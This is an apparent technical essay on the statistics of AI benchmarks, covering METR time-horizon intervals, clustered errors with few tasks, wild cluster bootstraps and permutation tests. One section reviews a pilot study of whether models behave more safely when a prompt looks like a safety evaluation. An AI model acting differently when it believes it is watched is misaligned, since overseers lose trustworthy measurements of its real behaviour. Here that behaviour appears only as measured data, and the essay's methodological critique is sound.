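The published intervals for time horizons are wide. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports its interval as 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

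The upper limits are so high because few families contain long tasks. Suppose three families account for nearly all the long tasks an agent fails. About 5 percent of resamples omit all three, which leaves little evidence of failure on long tasks, so the fitted horizon can be longer than any task in the suite. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the upper limit for Opus 4.6.

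Adding more tasks from the same families would not help much. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, 20 long tasks in four families of five give about as much information as 7 independent tasks, and enlarging those families could never raise that above 8.

Small groups of tasks have already changed METR's results. In its March note, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0 to 50 percent, and Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation problems, which all five are. Judging by their names, each of the five is probably a family of its own. If so, the family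 bootstrap treats them as independent, even though a model that is good at optimisation will tend to do well on all of them. The interval for Opus 4.6 would then be too narrow, even though it already runs from 5 to 66 hours.

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) made a similar point earlier about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It noted that the model succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four hours, yet METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The post objected to drawing large conclusions from only 14 tasks in the decisive range.

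METR's bootstrap also treats the lengths as exact. In its March note, METR estimated that 80 percent of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. By contrast, ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14 percent. The trend is much more reliable than any single horizon, because the horizons' doubling time across model generations changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

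In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The analyses by Nguyen and Fithian and by Zhao use METR's older tasks.

### The effect of length is uneven

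METR's curve assumes that every doubling of length has the same effect on the log odds. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by giving each task its own difficulty:

log odds of success = ability of the model − β × difficulty of the task

difficulty of the task = f(length) + family effect + task effect

The function f can be any smooth function that never decreases. The family effect is a deviation shared by all tasks in a family, and it replaces METR's square-root weights. The task effect lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Another parameter allows runs of the same model on the same task to resemble each other more than difficulty alone would predict.

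The fitted f was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. This means a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted success in the fifth. They kept each family in a single group so that a curve couldn't appear accurate only because it had been fitted to nearly identical tasks. They compared their model and a simpler version of it with a logistic curve that has the same slope for all AI models. Both flexible versions predicted better than the logistic curve on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting, but for most individual AI models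 the intervals were too wide to confirm a difference. The improvement was mostly in AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for the strongest AI models the three curves were nearly the same.

Because METR's curve has a rigid shape, improving the results of the strongest models can also lower their horizons. In its March note, METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, which raises it at the long end, where few tasks constrain it.

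### What the success curve cannot identify

In November 2026, Zhao proved that the curve cannot support the conclusion that an agent's risk of a fatal mistake per minute falls as a task goes on, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Several analysts had drawn that conclusion by reading the curve as a description of what happens while an agent works, with each extra minute bringing another chance of a fatal mistake.

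Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30 percent chance for a hard one. Its success rate is 60 percent on one-hour tasks, 45 percent on two-hour tasks and 38 percent on three-hour tasks. The chance of getting through another hour seems to rise from 60 percent in the first hour to 75 percent in the second and 84 percent in the third, but it is constant within each task. The average rises only because easy tasks account for a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer. Zhao showed that if METR's curve has a slope below 1, the risk of failure within each task could be falling, constant or rising. If the slope is exactly 1, the risk could only be constant or rising.

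Repeated runs can supply some of the missing information. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. The curve for two successes then lies exactly one doubling of length to the left of the curve for one. The gap is smaller if the risk rises during the task and larger if it falls.

Zhao estimated the gap for each model by resampling families 1,000 times. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the median gap for the ten models with the longest horizons was 0.52 doublings, and nine of their ten intervals lay entirely below one, which points to a rising risk. Only six intervals did so when Zhao weighted all tasks equally, and none did when he used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The result was more consistent in an older release of METR's data, where all five leading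 models had intervals below one, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches to exclude problems that affected a whole batch. No interval in either release lay entirely above one, so the data contain no evidence of falling risk.

These intervals assume that runs are independent once the task is fixed and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, neither of which can be verified from the data. The intervals may also be somewhat too narrow, since nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 88 to 95 percent of the time in Zhao's simulations. A gap below one could also arise because a task's difficulty for an AI model grows faster than the time it takes a person, even if the work does not get riskier as it goes on.

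The curve also doesn't predict future progress. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four models of how horizons grow fitted METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Predicting failure and causing it

There is strong evidence that length predicts success on tasks like METR's. The prediction works on task families that were not used to fit the curve, although it is weak for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. It does not carry over to every other kind of work. In its January note, METR reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours the job takes.

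Agents may fail more often on longer tasks for reasons other than length. Suppose the short task families in a suite are mostly look-ups with clear answers, and the long ones are mostly research projects that require judgement. The slope for length then also includes the effect of needing judgement. Clustered standard errors and bootstraps do not remove this bias, because they change only the width of the confidence interval.

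OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied more by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing code to serve models to users. These kinds of work may also differ in length, so the figures do not separate the effect of task length from that of the kind of work.

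One remedy is to compare tasks within the same family. A regression with a separate intercept for each family removes the effect of every trait that the family's tasks share, and estimates the effect of length only from differences within families. Families with a single task then contribute nothing to the slope, and the narrower range of lengths makes the estimate less precise. Nguyen and Fithian's family effect does not remove these shared traits, because their model assumes that the effect averages zero at every length. If families with longer tasks tend to require more judgement, f absorbs the difference. Neither reanalysis estimates a slope only from differences within families.

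Even within a family, a longer task may differ from a shorter one in more than length. Zhao recommends testing agents on progressively longer portions of the same task, with several runs at each length. Researchers could also insert an error partway through to see whether the agent recovers or makes further mistakes because of it.

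## Effects of prompt wording measured on about twenty tasks

Studies of how wording changes a model's behaviour often contain tens of thousands of responses to only about twenty tasks. Generating another response is easy, but someone has to write and check each new task, and sometimes translate it into several languages. If the effect of the wording differs from task to task, the tasks are the clusters, and a clustered standard error based on 20 of them tends to be too small.

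### What goes wrong with few clusters

Bowyer and colleagues showed in simulations that clustered intervals are too narrow in small datasets, partly because residuals measured from an estimate are smaller than the true errors. For an average over G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance, which is 5 percent too low with 20 clusters and 20 percent too low with five. The shortfall can be larger for a slope because clusters with extreme factor values pull the fitted line towards them, which shrinks their residuals the most. Those clusters also contribute most to the slope's uncertainty.

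The usual correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1) × (N − 1)/(N − k), where G is the number of clusters, N the number of observations and k the number of coefficients (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023, *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*). With thousands of responses, the second fraction is almost exactly 1, so the correction depends almost entirely on the number of clusters.

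This correction does not make the standard error any less variable from one sample to the next, which is why researchers also use a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives the false positive rate of a test that makes neither correction, for clusters of equal size with normally distributed averages:

| Clusters | False positives at a nominal 5% | Threshold from the t distribution |
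|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.4% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7.1% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.01 |

Under these ideal conditions, the two corrections together restore the 5 percent false positive rate exactly. Real clusters differ in size and factor values, so the tests usually perform worse than the table shows. Didenko and colleagues put the false positive rate at 8 to 12 percent for panels of 11 to 20 models, where each model is a cluster.

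A more thorough correction is the cluster jackknife. The researcher drops each cluster in turn, refits the regression and computes the standard error from how much the estimate changes. The standard error therefore reflects the influence of clusters that strongly affect the fitted line. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap* (2023) traces alternatives of this kind to 2002 and notes that they used to be hard to compute on large datasets. With 20 prompts, the jackknife takes only 20 extra regressions.

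### Gender in generated media

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of eliciting a model's associations between gender and work. A direct prompt asked who usually performs a role in a given country. An indirect prompt asked for a script or other media about a person in that role, without mentioning gender. The study covered 22 roles (12 occupations and 10 domestic activities), eight models, four countries and five languages. Direct answers received a score from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). Generated media received −2 for a male protagonist, +2 for a female one and 0 if the gender was unclear.

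A regression on 37,707 responses, adjusted for model, role and nationality, estimated that scores were 0.72 lower when the model generated media. The 95 percent interval was −1.10 to −0.34, with standard errors clustered by role.

Both kinds of prompt covered every role, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the large differences between roles in how much scores shifted. Scores fell for 15 of the 22 roles, including by 2.10 for cooks and 1.83 for playing with children, but rose by 0.78 for legislators.

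These 22 published shifts average −0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.89, so a t-test on them alone has a standard error of 0.89 ÷ √22 = 0.19. This is almost the same as the regression's clustered standard error of 0.195. A naive standard error would be at most about 0.02, because scores between −2 and +2 cannot have a standard deviation above 2.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

Since 22 clusters are few, Kazemi and colleagues checked their p-value with the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, developed for datasets with about five to 30 clusters. In their simulations, it reduced false positive rates of 10 percent to the nominal 5 percent. Unlike the ordinary cluster bootstrap, the wild version keeps every cluster and changes the signs of its residuals:

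1. Fit the full regression and divide the estimated effect by its clustered standard error. For the gender study, this t-statistic is −3.69.
2. Fit the regression again with the effect fixed at zero, and keep the fitted scores and the residuals.
3. Toss a coin for each role. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of every residual for that role.
4. Add the residuals to the fitted scores from step 2. This creates an artificial dataset in which the type of prompt has no effect.
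5. Fit the full regression to the artificial data and compute its t-statistic, including a new clustered standard error.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times (4,999 in this study). The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

Reversing the signs of all the residuals in a role together leaves the product of any two of them unchanged, which preserves the dependence within the role. The artificial datasets also have the same 22 roles, with the same number of responses in each and the same arrangement of prompts. Their standard errors are therefore too small and too variable in roughly the same way as the real one, which widens the spread of the artificial t-statistics. The real t-statistic is compared with this wider distribution instead of the normal distribution.

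The p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The higher value corresponds to nine of the 4,999 artificial t-statistics, so another run could easily give a value from 0.001 to 0.003. A t distribution with 21 degrees of freedom gives 0.0014, so this simple correction was about as good as the bootstrap here, as expected when every cluster contains both conditions in similar proportions.

A scoring decision had a larger effect. Direct answers could take five values and protagonists only three, so Kazemi and colleagues repeated the analysis with the direct answers also reduced to three. The shift fell to −0.54, with p = 0.044 from the normal distribution and 0.053 from the bootstrap. These p-values are practically the same evidence, even though one is below 0.05 and the other above it.

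The study applied the bootstrap only to these two pooled estimates, although its results for separate languages are also based on 22 roles. The shifts of −1.36 in Hindi and −1.27 in Yoruba are too large for the correction to matter. For English prompts about Americans, the estimate of −0.44 has a p-value of about 0.03 from the normal distribution and 0.04 from the t distribution.

No test of this kind can correct for the choice of roles. The models tended to shift roles associated with women towards men, while roles already associated with men had little room to shift further and often moved slightly the other way. A list with more engineers and legislators would therefore have produced an average closer to zero than −0.72.

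### Prompts that look like an evaluation

The correction matters more when the outcome is rare. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. They wrote 20 requests, ranging from harmless to dangerous, with two paraphrases of each. They introduced every request in three ways: as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user and as a standalone request. Another language model classified each response as a refusal, harmful compliance or something else.

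They also asked whether later training changes the effect of the evaluation wording. They compared the base model of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the version trained to follow instructions. Each version answered every combination of paraphrase and introduction seven times, which gave 84 responses per request and 1,680 in total. The quantity of interest is an interaction, meaning how much the effect of the evaluation wording, compared with the neutral wording, differs between the two versions.

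| Outcome | Base model, neutral → evaluation | Trained model, neutral → evaluation | Interaction (log odds) | Clustered p | Bootstrap p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 25.7% → 25.7% | 47.5% → 59.3% | +0.48 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Harmful compliance | 19.6% → 26.1% | 6.4% → 3.6% | −0.99 | 0.025 | 0.18 |

The clustered p-values come from a logistic regression clustered by request. For the bootstrap, Burnat and Davidson drew 20 requests with replacement 1,000 times. Each time, they refitted the regression and computed (resampled estimate − original estimate) ÷ resampled standard error. The p-value is the share of these statistics at least as far from zero as the original z-score. This is the ordinary cluster bootstrap applied to a t-statistic, not the wild cluster bootstrap.

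For refusals, the two methods agree, and a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.065. For harmful compliance, their p-values differ by a factor of seven. Burnat and Davidson kept 0.025 as their main result and attributed the higher value to a known weakness of this bootstrap in logistic regressions with rare outcomes. Some resamples contain hardly any harmful responses under one of the wordings, so the regression produces unstable standard errors and extreme t-statistics. The estimate looked stable, since it was negative in 99.5 percent of resamples and its median was −1.07.

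The data are sparse enough for this weakness to matter. The trained model gave only 48 harmful responses out of 840, all to eight of the 20 requests, including 29 to a single request. About 36 percent of resamples omit that request. A resample also contains only about 13 different requests on average, so it has too few harmful responses more often than a fresh set of 20 requests would. The value of 0.18 is therefore probably too high.

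But this does not make 0.025 reliable. The original standard error comes from the same formula and the same few harmful responses, so it would probably also vary a great deal from one set of 20 requests to another, while a calculation based on the normal distribution treats it as fixed. Extreme results were also common, with about 175 of the 974 usable resamples having a t-statistic beyond the original z-score of 2.25, compared with about 24 expected under a normal distribution. Even the simplest correction, using the t distribution, raises 0.025 to 0.036.

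The consistent negative sign is better evidence. The estimate stayed negative in nearly all the resamples that omitted the most productive request, so its direction does not depend on that one request. But with few clusters, the spread of resampled estimates understates the true uncertainty, which weakens sign counting as a test. Burnat and Davidson also fitted a Bayesian model, whose 95 percent interval for the interaction was −1.80 to −0.51. The model gives each request its own rate of harmful responses but assumes the wording has the same effect on all of them, which is the assumption in doubt.

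Measuring the effect in percentage points would avoid much of the trouble. The evaluation wording raised harmful compliance by 6.5 points in the base model and lowered it by 2.8 points in the trained one, an interaction of −9.3 points. An ordinary linear regression can estimate this interaction without taking logarithms of rates close to zero, and the wild cluster bootstrap can then test it by reversing the signs of the regression's residuals. Without such a test, the evidence that training changed the wording's effect on harmful compliance is suggestive at best.

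A related result in the study has the same problem. The evaluation wording reduced the trained model's harmful compliance by 3.6 points compared with the live-user wording (p = 0.024, from a rank test over requests). Fourteen of the 20 requests showed no difference, and the other six all differed in the same direction. With only six differences, an exact version of the test cannot give a p-value below 2/64, or 0.031, so the published value presumably comes from an approximation. The clustered logistic regression gives p = 0.175 for the same comparison.

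Burnat and Davidson describe the study as a pilot and plan a version with 480 requests. More requests would not settle a disagreement between judges about what counts as harmful. The effect of the evaluation wording on harmful compliance differed significantly between the trained OLMo-3 and three of four other instruction-tuned models under the first judge, but only one of the four under a second judge.

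### Sign patterns and rare factors

The number of clusters limits how small a p-value the wild cluster bootstrap can produce. With G clusters there are 2^G patterns of signs. One pattern reproduces the original data and its opposite reverses the sign of the t-statistic, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 2^G. The 22 roles have more than four million patterns, so their minimum is negligible. With six clusters the minimum is 0.031, and with five it is 0.0625, so a test with five clusters can never be significant at the 0.05 threshold.

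The p-value also becomes ambiguous. With five clusters, about one artificial dataset in 16 has a t-statistic exactly as large as the real one, so counting these ties or not changes the p-value by 0.0625. Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, pointed out this ambiguity and found that existing bootstraps performed poorly with fewer than 11 clusters. His remedy multiplies each cluster's residuals by one of six equally likely numbers instead of by 1 or −1. The numbers are ±√0.5, ±1 and ±√1.5, which have an average of zero and a variance of 1, as 1 and −1 do. Five clusters then have 6^5 = 7,776 patterns instead of 32, which makes the p-value nearly continuous, although the data still contain only five clusters.

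*The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters* examines data with few clusters and many observations in each, which is typical of prompt studies. It gives conditions under which a version of the test that compares estimates instead of t-statistics remains valid. One condition is that the factor has a similar distribution in every cluster. Prompt studies can meet this condition by giving every task the same mix of wordings.

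The method fails in the opposite case, when a factor is present in only a few clusters, even if there are many clusters overall. Suppose only one of 20 tasks involves medicine, and a researcher tests whether models refuse medical tasks more often. The regression fits the medical task's average exactly, so that task's residuals sum to zero and it adds nothing to the clustered variance, although it is the main source of uncertainty. The standard error is then about 4.5 times too small. With two medical tasks, it is still about 1.3 times too small and depends heavily on the difference between those two tasks.

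MacKinnon and Webb (2017) warn in *The Wild Bootstrap for Few (Treated) Clusters* that both the t distribution and the wild cluster bootstrap fail in this situation. If the researcher imposes the null hypothesis in the bootstrap, the medical task keeps a large residual in every artificial dataset, so nearly all the artificial t-statistics are large and the test almost never rejects. If the researcher does not impose it, the task's residuals add up to zero in every dataset and the test rejects far too often. The only dependable remedy is to write more medical tasks.

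### Five pairs of models

Sometimes the clusters are models instead of prompts, and researchers often cannot add many more models. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 940,000 short exchanges in which one model replied to a forum post and a second model replied to the first. Among other things, it measured how often the second model hedged with phrases such as "perhaps" or "I think".

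One of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons between model families had only five distinct pairs of models. They resampled the pairs and then the exchanges within each pair, which gave intervals about 1.5 times wider than resampling exchanges alone. This ratio is weak evidence of how much the pairs differ, because two-stage resampling, like METR's hierarchical bootstrap, counts some chance variation twice. For an average over five equally large pairs, it would widen the interval by about a third even if the pairs were identical.

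The wider interval is probably still too narrow. Resampling five clusters understates the standard error by about 11 percent, and the t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a threshold of 2.78. Correcting for both would widen a purely cluster-based interval by another factor of about 1.6. This correction assumes that the five pair averages are roughly normal, and five values are too few to check that. The wild bootstrap can't give a p-value below 0.0625. Webb's weights make the result smoother, but the data still cover only five pairs. A researcher can report the five results separately and limit the conclusion to those pairs.

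The small number of models also limits the study's main claim, that differences in training after the base model matter more than differences between model families. Its tests use 10,000 or more forum posts, enough to show reliably that particular models differ on posts of this kind, but the study covers too few training methods and families to show that training methods matter more in general. One model, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accounts for most of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of three-model panels on a scale where higher values mean more varied conversational habits. A panel of three differently trained Llama models scored 0.251, and a panel from three families scored 0.034. When they replaced the distilled model with another Llama variant, the first panel's score fell to 0.005.

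### More prompts or more generations

The variance of an estimated wording effect has two parts:

variance = (variance of the effect between prompts + variance from random responses) ÷ number of prompts

Only adding prompts reduces the contribution of the first part. Didenko and colleagues cite a model fitted by Żatuchin in which increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

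In the gender study, the 22 shifts have a variance of 0.79. Each role had about 1,700 responses, so random variation in the responses accounts for at most about 0.01 of that, leaving 0.78 between roles. With K responses per role to each kind of prompt, random variation in the responses adds at most 8/K to the variance. This bound ignores the dependence between responses to a role that come from the same model or language.

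| Roles | Responses per role to each kind of prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 850 | 37,400 | 0.189 |
| 22 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.188 |
| 22 | 100 | 4,400 | 0.198 |
| 44 | 425 | 37,400 | 0.135 |
| 187 | 100 | 37,400 | 0.068 |

With the same 22 roles, the study could have discarded almost nine tenths of its responses and lost hardly any precision on the average effect. Spreading the same number of responses over 187 similar roles would have made the standard error almost three times smaller and removed the few-cluster problem.

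New prompts do cost more than new generations. If adding a prompt costs as much as c pairs of responses, one to each wording, the most efficient number of pairs per prompt is

K = √(c × variance of one pair's difference ÷ variance of the effect between prompts)

For the gender study, the ratio of variances is at most 8 ÷ 0.78, or about 10. Even if adding a role took as many resources as collecting 1,000 pairs of responses, the best design would collect only about 100 pairs per role. The study collected the equivalent of several hundred, which also allowed comparisons between eight models and five languages. For estimating the average effect alone, 850 pairs per role would be best only if adding a role took as many resources as collecting 70,000 pairs.

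## Two AI agents compared on fourteen families of tasks

A standard error is hard to estimate from few clusters, but a permutation test does not need one. The researcher rearranges the data in ways that would make no difference if the factor had no effect, then counts how often a rearranged dataset gives a result at least as large as the real one.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used a permutation test to check whether the choice of model explains success on 136 software deployment tasks. In each task, an AI agent receives an application and has to write or repair the configuration files that make it run as a service. A program then rebuilds the service from those files, and the agent solves the task only if the service passes every layer of checks. The tasks fall into 14 families, such as fixing failed builds or setting up alerts. Each family has 3 to 18 tasks, which share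 much of their structure.

Each of seven models attempted every task once. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 102 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 99 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 72. The question is whether Gemini 3.6 Flash's leads of 3 and 30 tasks over the other two are larger than chance would produce.

### From exchangeability to a p-value

Observations are exchangeable if rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and they don't have to be independent. For example, the scores on ten equally demanding questions about one passage are correlated, but they are exchangeable with each other because every pair has the same correlation. They are not exchangeable with scores on questions about other passages, because moving one to another passage would separate it from the nine scores it is correlated with.

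A permutation test starts from a null hypothesis that makes certain rearrangements harmless. For two models, the null hypothesis is that the labels "first model" and "second model" are interchangeable, so swapping them produces data that were just as probable as the real data. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the difference between the models' success rates.
2. Rearrange the labels in one of the ways that the null hypothesis permits, and recompute the statistic.
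3. Repeat this for every permitted rearrangement, or for a large random sample of them. The resulting values form the reference distribution.
4. Compute the p-value as the share of values at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset is one of many equally probable arrangements, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of being among the most extreme 5 percent. This argument works for any number of clusters and does not require a normal distribution.

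When a researcher draws B random rearrangements and b of them are at least as extreme as the real result, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) ÷ (B + 1)

The real arrangement is also one of the permitted ones, so it counts once in both the numerator and the denominator. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which no finite sample of shuffles can justify. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.001 with 999 shuffles and 0.0001 with 9,999. This limit matters when a researcher runs many tests. Comparing every pair of 13 models takes 78 tests, and a standard correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 78, or about 0.00064, which 999 shuffles cannot produce.

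### One sign per family

To compare two models, Ding and colleagues give each task a difference d of +1 if only the first model solved it, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if both or neither did. They add up the differences in each family to get the family's total, D. The statistic is

T = (1/136) × sum over families of (sign × D)

where every sign is +1 in the real data. Swapping the two models' labels on a family changes its sign to −1. All tasks in a family change together, so the rearranged data keep whatever resemblance exists between them.

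With 14 families there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to assign the signs, few enough for a computer to check them all. (The original procedure drew 20,000 random assignments, more than exist.) For Gemini 3.6 Flash against Flash-Lite, 24 assignments gave one model or the other a lead of at least 30 tasks, so p = 24 ÷ 16,384 = 0.0015. The count includes the real assignment, so adding 1 is unnecessary. For Gemini 3.6 Flash against Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 assignments gave one model or the other a lead of at least three tasks, so p = 0.59.

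The results by type of task show why the two p-values are so different:

| Type of task | Tasks | Lead of Gemini 3.6 Flash over Flash-Lite | Lead over Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging applications in containers | 49 | +12 | −2 |
| Running several services together | 48 | +5 | +2 |
| Health monitoring | 34 | +11 | +1 |
| All three combined | 5 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | 136 | +30 | +3 |

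The lead over Flash-Lite appears in every type of task, so most sign changes reduce it. The lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is small and reverses in some types of task, so randomly changing the signs often produces a larger one.

Ding and colleagues report tests for these two of the 21 possible pairs of models. Multiplying 0.0015 by 21 gives 0.031, so the result for Flash-Lite would still be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing every pair.

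### Why tasks cannot change sign separately

Suppose two models attempt three families of four tasks each. Each family depends on a single skill, such as connecting containers over a network, that only one of the models has. That model solves all four tasks and the other solves none. Neither model is better overall, so each is equally likely to have any given skill. By luck, the first model has all three skills and leads by 12 tasks.

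With one sign per family there are eight assignments. Two of them give one model or the other a lead of 12, and the other six give a lead of four, so p = 2/8 = 0.25. This is correct, because three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

If the researcher lets each task change sign separately, there are 4,096 assignments. Only two give a lead of 12 in either direction, so p = 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. This counts three pieces of evidence as 12. The lead has a standard deviation of 6.9 tasks when families change sign and 3.5 when tasks do. The variance is therefore four times as large when families change sign, which is the design effect for clusters of four identical results.

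The p-value of 0.0005 validly rejects the hypothesis that the two models are interchangeable on each task separately. But it isn't reliable evidence about whether the first model is better on tasks of this kind, because the second could just as easily do better on the next family.

A separate comparison in *FDE-Bench* does use single tasks. An engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23 of 25 tasks, and the model working alone solved 18. The outcomes differed on seven tasks, and the engineer did better on six of them. Of the 128 ways to assign signs to seven tasks, 16 are at least this uneven, so p = 0.125, which is not significant even though the test treats tasks in the same family as independent.

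### Choosing what to shuffle

If all items in a cluster share the same value of the factor, as when the factor is the topic of a passage, the researcher should keep each cluster intact and shuffle the factor's values among clusters. If the factor varies within clusters, the researcher can shuffle its values within each cluster, which preserves the cluster's overall difficulty.

Within-cluster shuffling tests the null hypothesis that the factor has no effect on any item. If the effect may differ between clusters and the question is about the average effect, shuffling single items repeats the mistake in the three-family example. For comparing two conditions, it is better to flip the sign of all the differences in a cluster together. By the same reasoning, related models can be shuffled within their model families, and a sequence can be shifted as a whole.

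*FDE-Bench* contains a factor that should be tested with both kinds of shuffle. In 66 tasks the agent writes a configuration from scratch, and in 70 it repairs a broken one. On average, the seven models solved 51.3 percent of the writing tasks and 82.0 percent of the repair tasks. All seven did better on repairs, but their results are not independent because they attempted the same tasks.

Six families contain only one kind of task. Three consist entirely of new configurations and three entirely of repairs, and together they have 64 tasks. The labels of these families can be arranged in only 20 ways, because there are 20 ways to choose three families out of six. If the statistic is the difference between family averages, a two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/20, or 0.10. The other eight families, with 72 tasks, contain both kinds, and shuffling the labels within them gives far more arrangements.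 A within-family test would therefore have much more power, but it would leave out almost half the tasks. Ding and colleagues do not report a test of this gap.

### Shuffling within groups in two benchmarks

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) shuffled within groups to check a measure of how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Language models picked, from sets of four questions, the ones where a mistake would have the most and the least serious consequences. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each question. Twenty-five people judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.71.

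Some of this agreement could come from differences between broad categories of questions. People and language models might both rate medical exam questions as more serious than trivia and still disagree about which medical questions matter most. Lei and colleagues therefore divided the 1,500 questions into 38 groups by source and by whether the question had an answer, and shuffled the language models' scores within each group. None of 9,999 shuffles gave a correlation as high as 0.71, so p = 1/10,000.

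The p-value shows that there is agreement within groups but not how strong it is. The correlation of 0.71 also includes agreement between groups, and the average correlation after shuffling would show how much that contributes. The test also doesn't establish Lei and colleagues' conclusion that the agreement is about individual questions. SuperGPQA, one of the sources, covers 285 academic disciplines. If people and language models merely agree that its medical questions are more serious than its philosophy questions, scores within that source are not exchangeable and the test can reject the null hypothesis. Shuffling within subjects would address this.

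*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed, energy use and memory use of code written by 13 models in seven programming languages. Its main set has 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode, and a smaller set has ten demanding programs. The paper calls each combination of a problem and a language a cell, and ranks models by how often one model's solution beats another's in the same cell.

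The first permutation test shuffles the model labels on the solutions within each cell and measures how far apart the models' estimated strengths are. On both sets, the models differed in speed and energy use (p < 0.001). For memory, the p-value was 0.09 on the LeetCode problems and 0.02 on the ten programs. This test shows that some models differ but not which ones.

The test may also give p-values that are too small. A model is likely to use the same algorithm for a problem in several languages, so its seven solutions to that problem are not independent. If each cell is shuffled separately, as the description suggests, shuffling removes this dependence. Rua and colleagues account for it in their separate comparisons of pairs of models by resampling whole problems. On the ten programs, resampling whole problems found speed differences in 21 of 78 pairs, while resampling cells found them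 in 33. The memory result (p = 0.02) rests on the same ten programs and is the most doubtful. It would be safer to shuffle the models once per problem and use the same order in all seven languages.

The second test shuffles the languages within each problem to test whether the ranking of models depends on the language. Its statistic is Kendall's τ between the model rankings for two languages, averaged over pairs of languages. A τ of 0.50 means that two rankings put 75 percent of the pairs of models in the same order. For the LeetCode problems, the real average was 0.50, compared with 0.72 after shuffling (p < 0.001). The baseline is 0.72 rather than 1 because rankings based on 99 problems would not agree perfectly even if language made no difference.

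Developers can't tell from the result whether the best model depends on the language. Models in the middle of the speed ranking changed rank the most between languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, ranked second in C++ and tenth in Python. No model was significantly faster than GPT-6 Astra in any of the seven languages.

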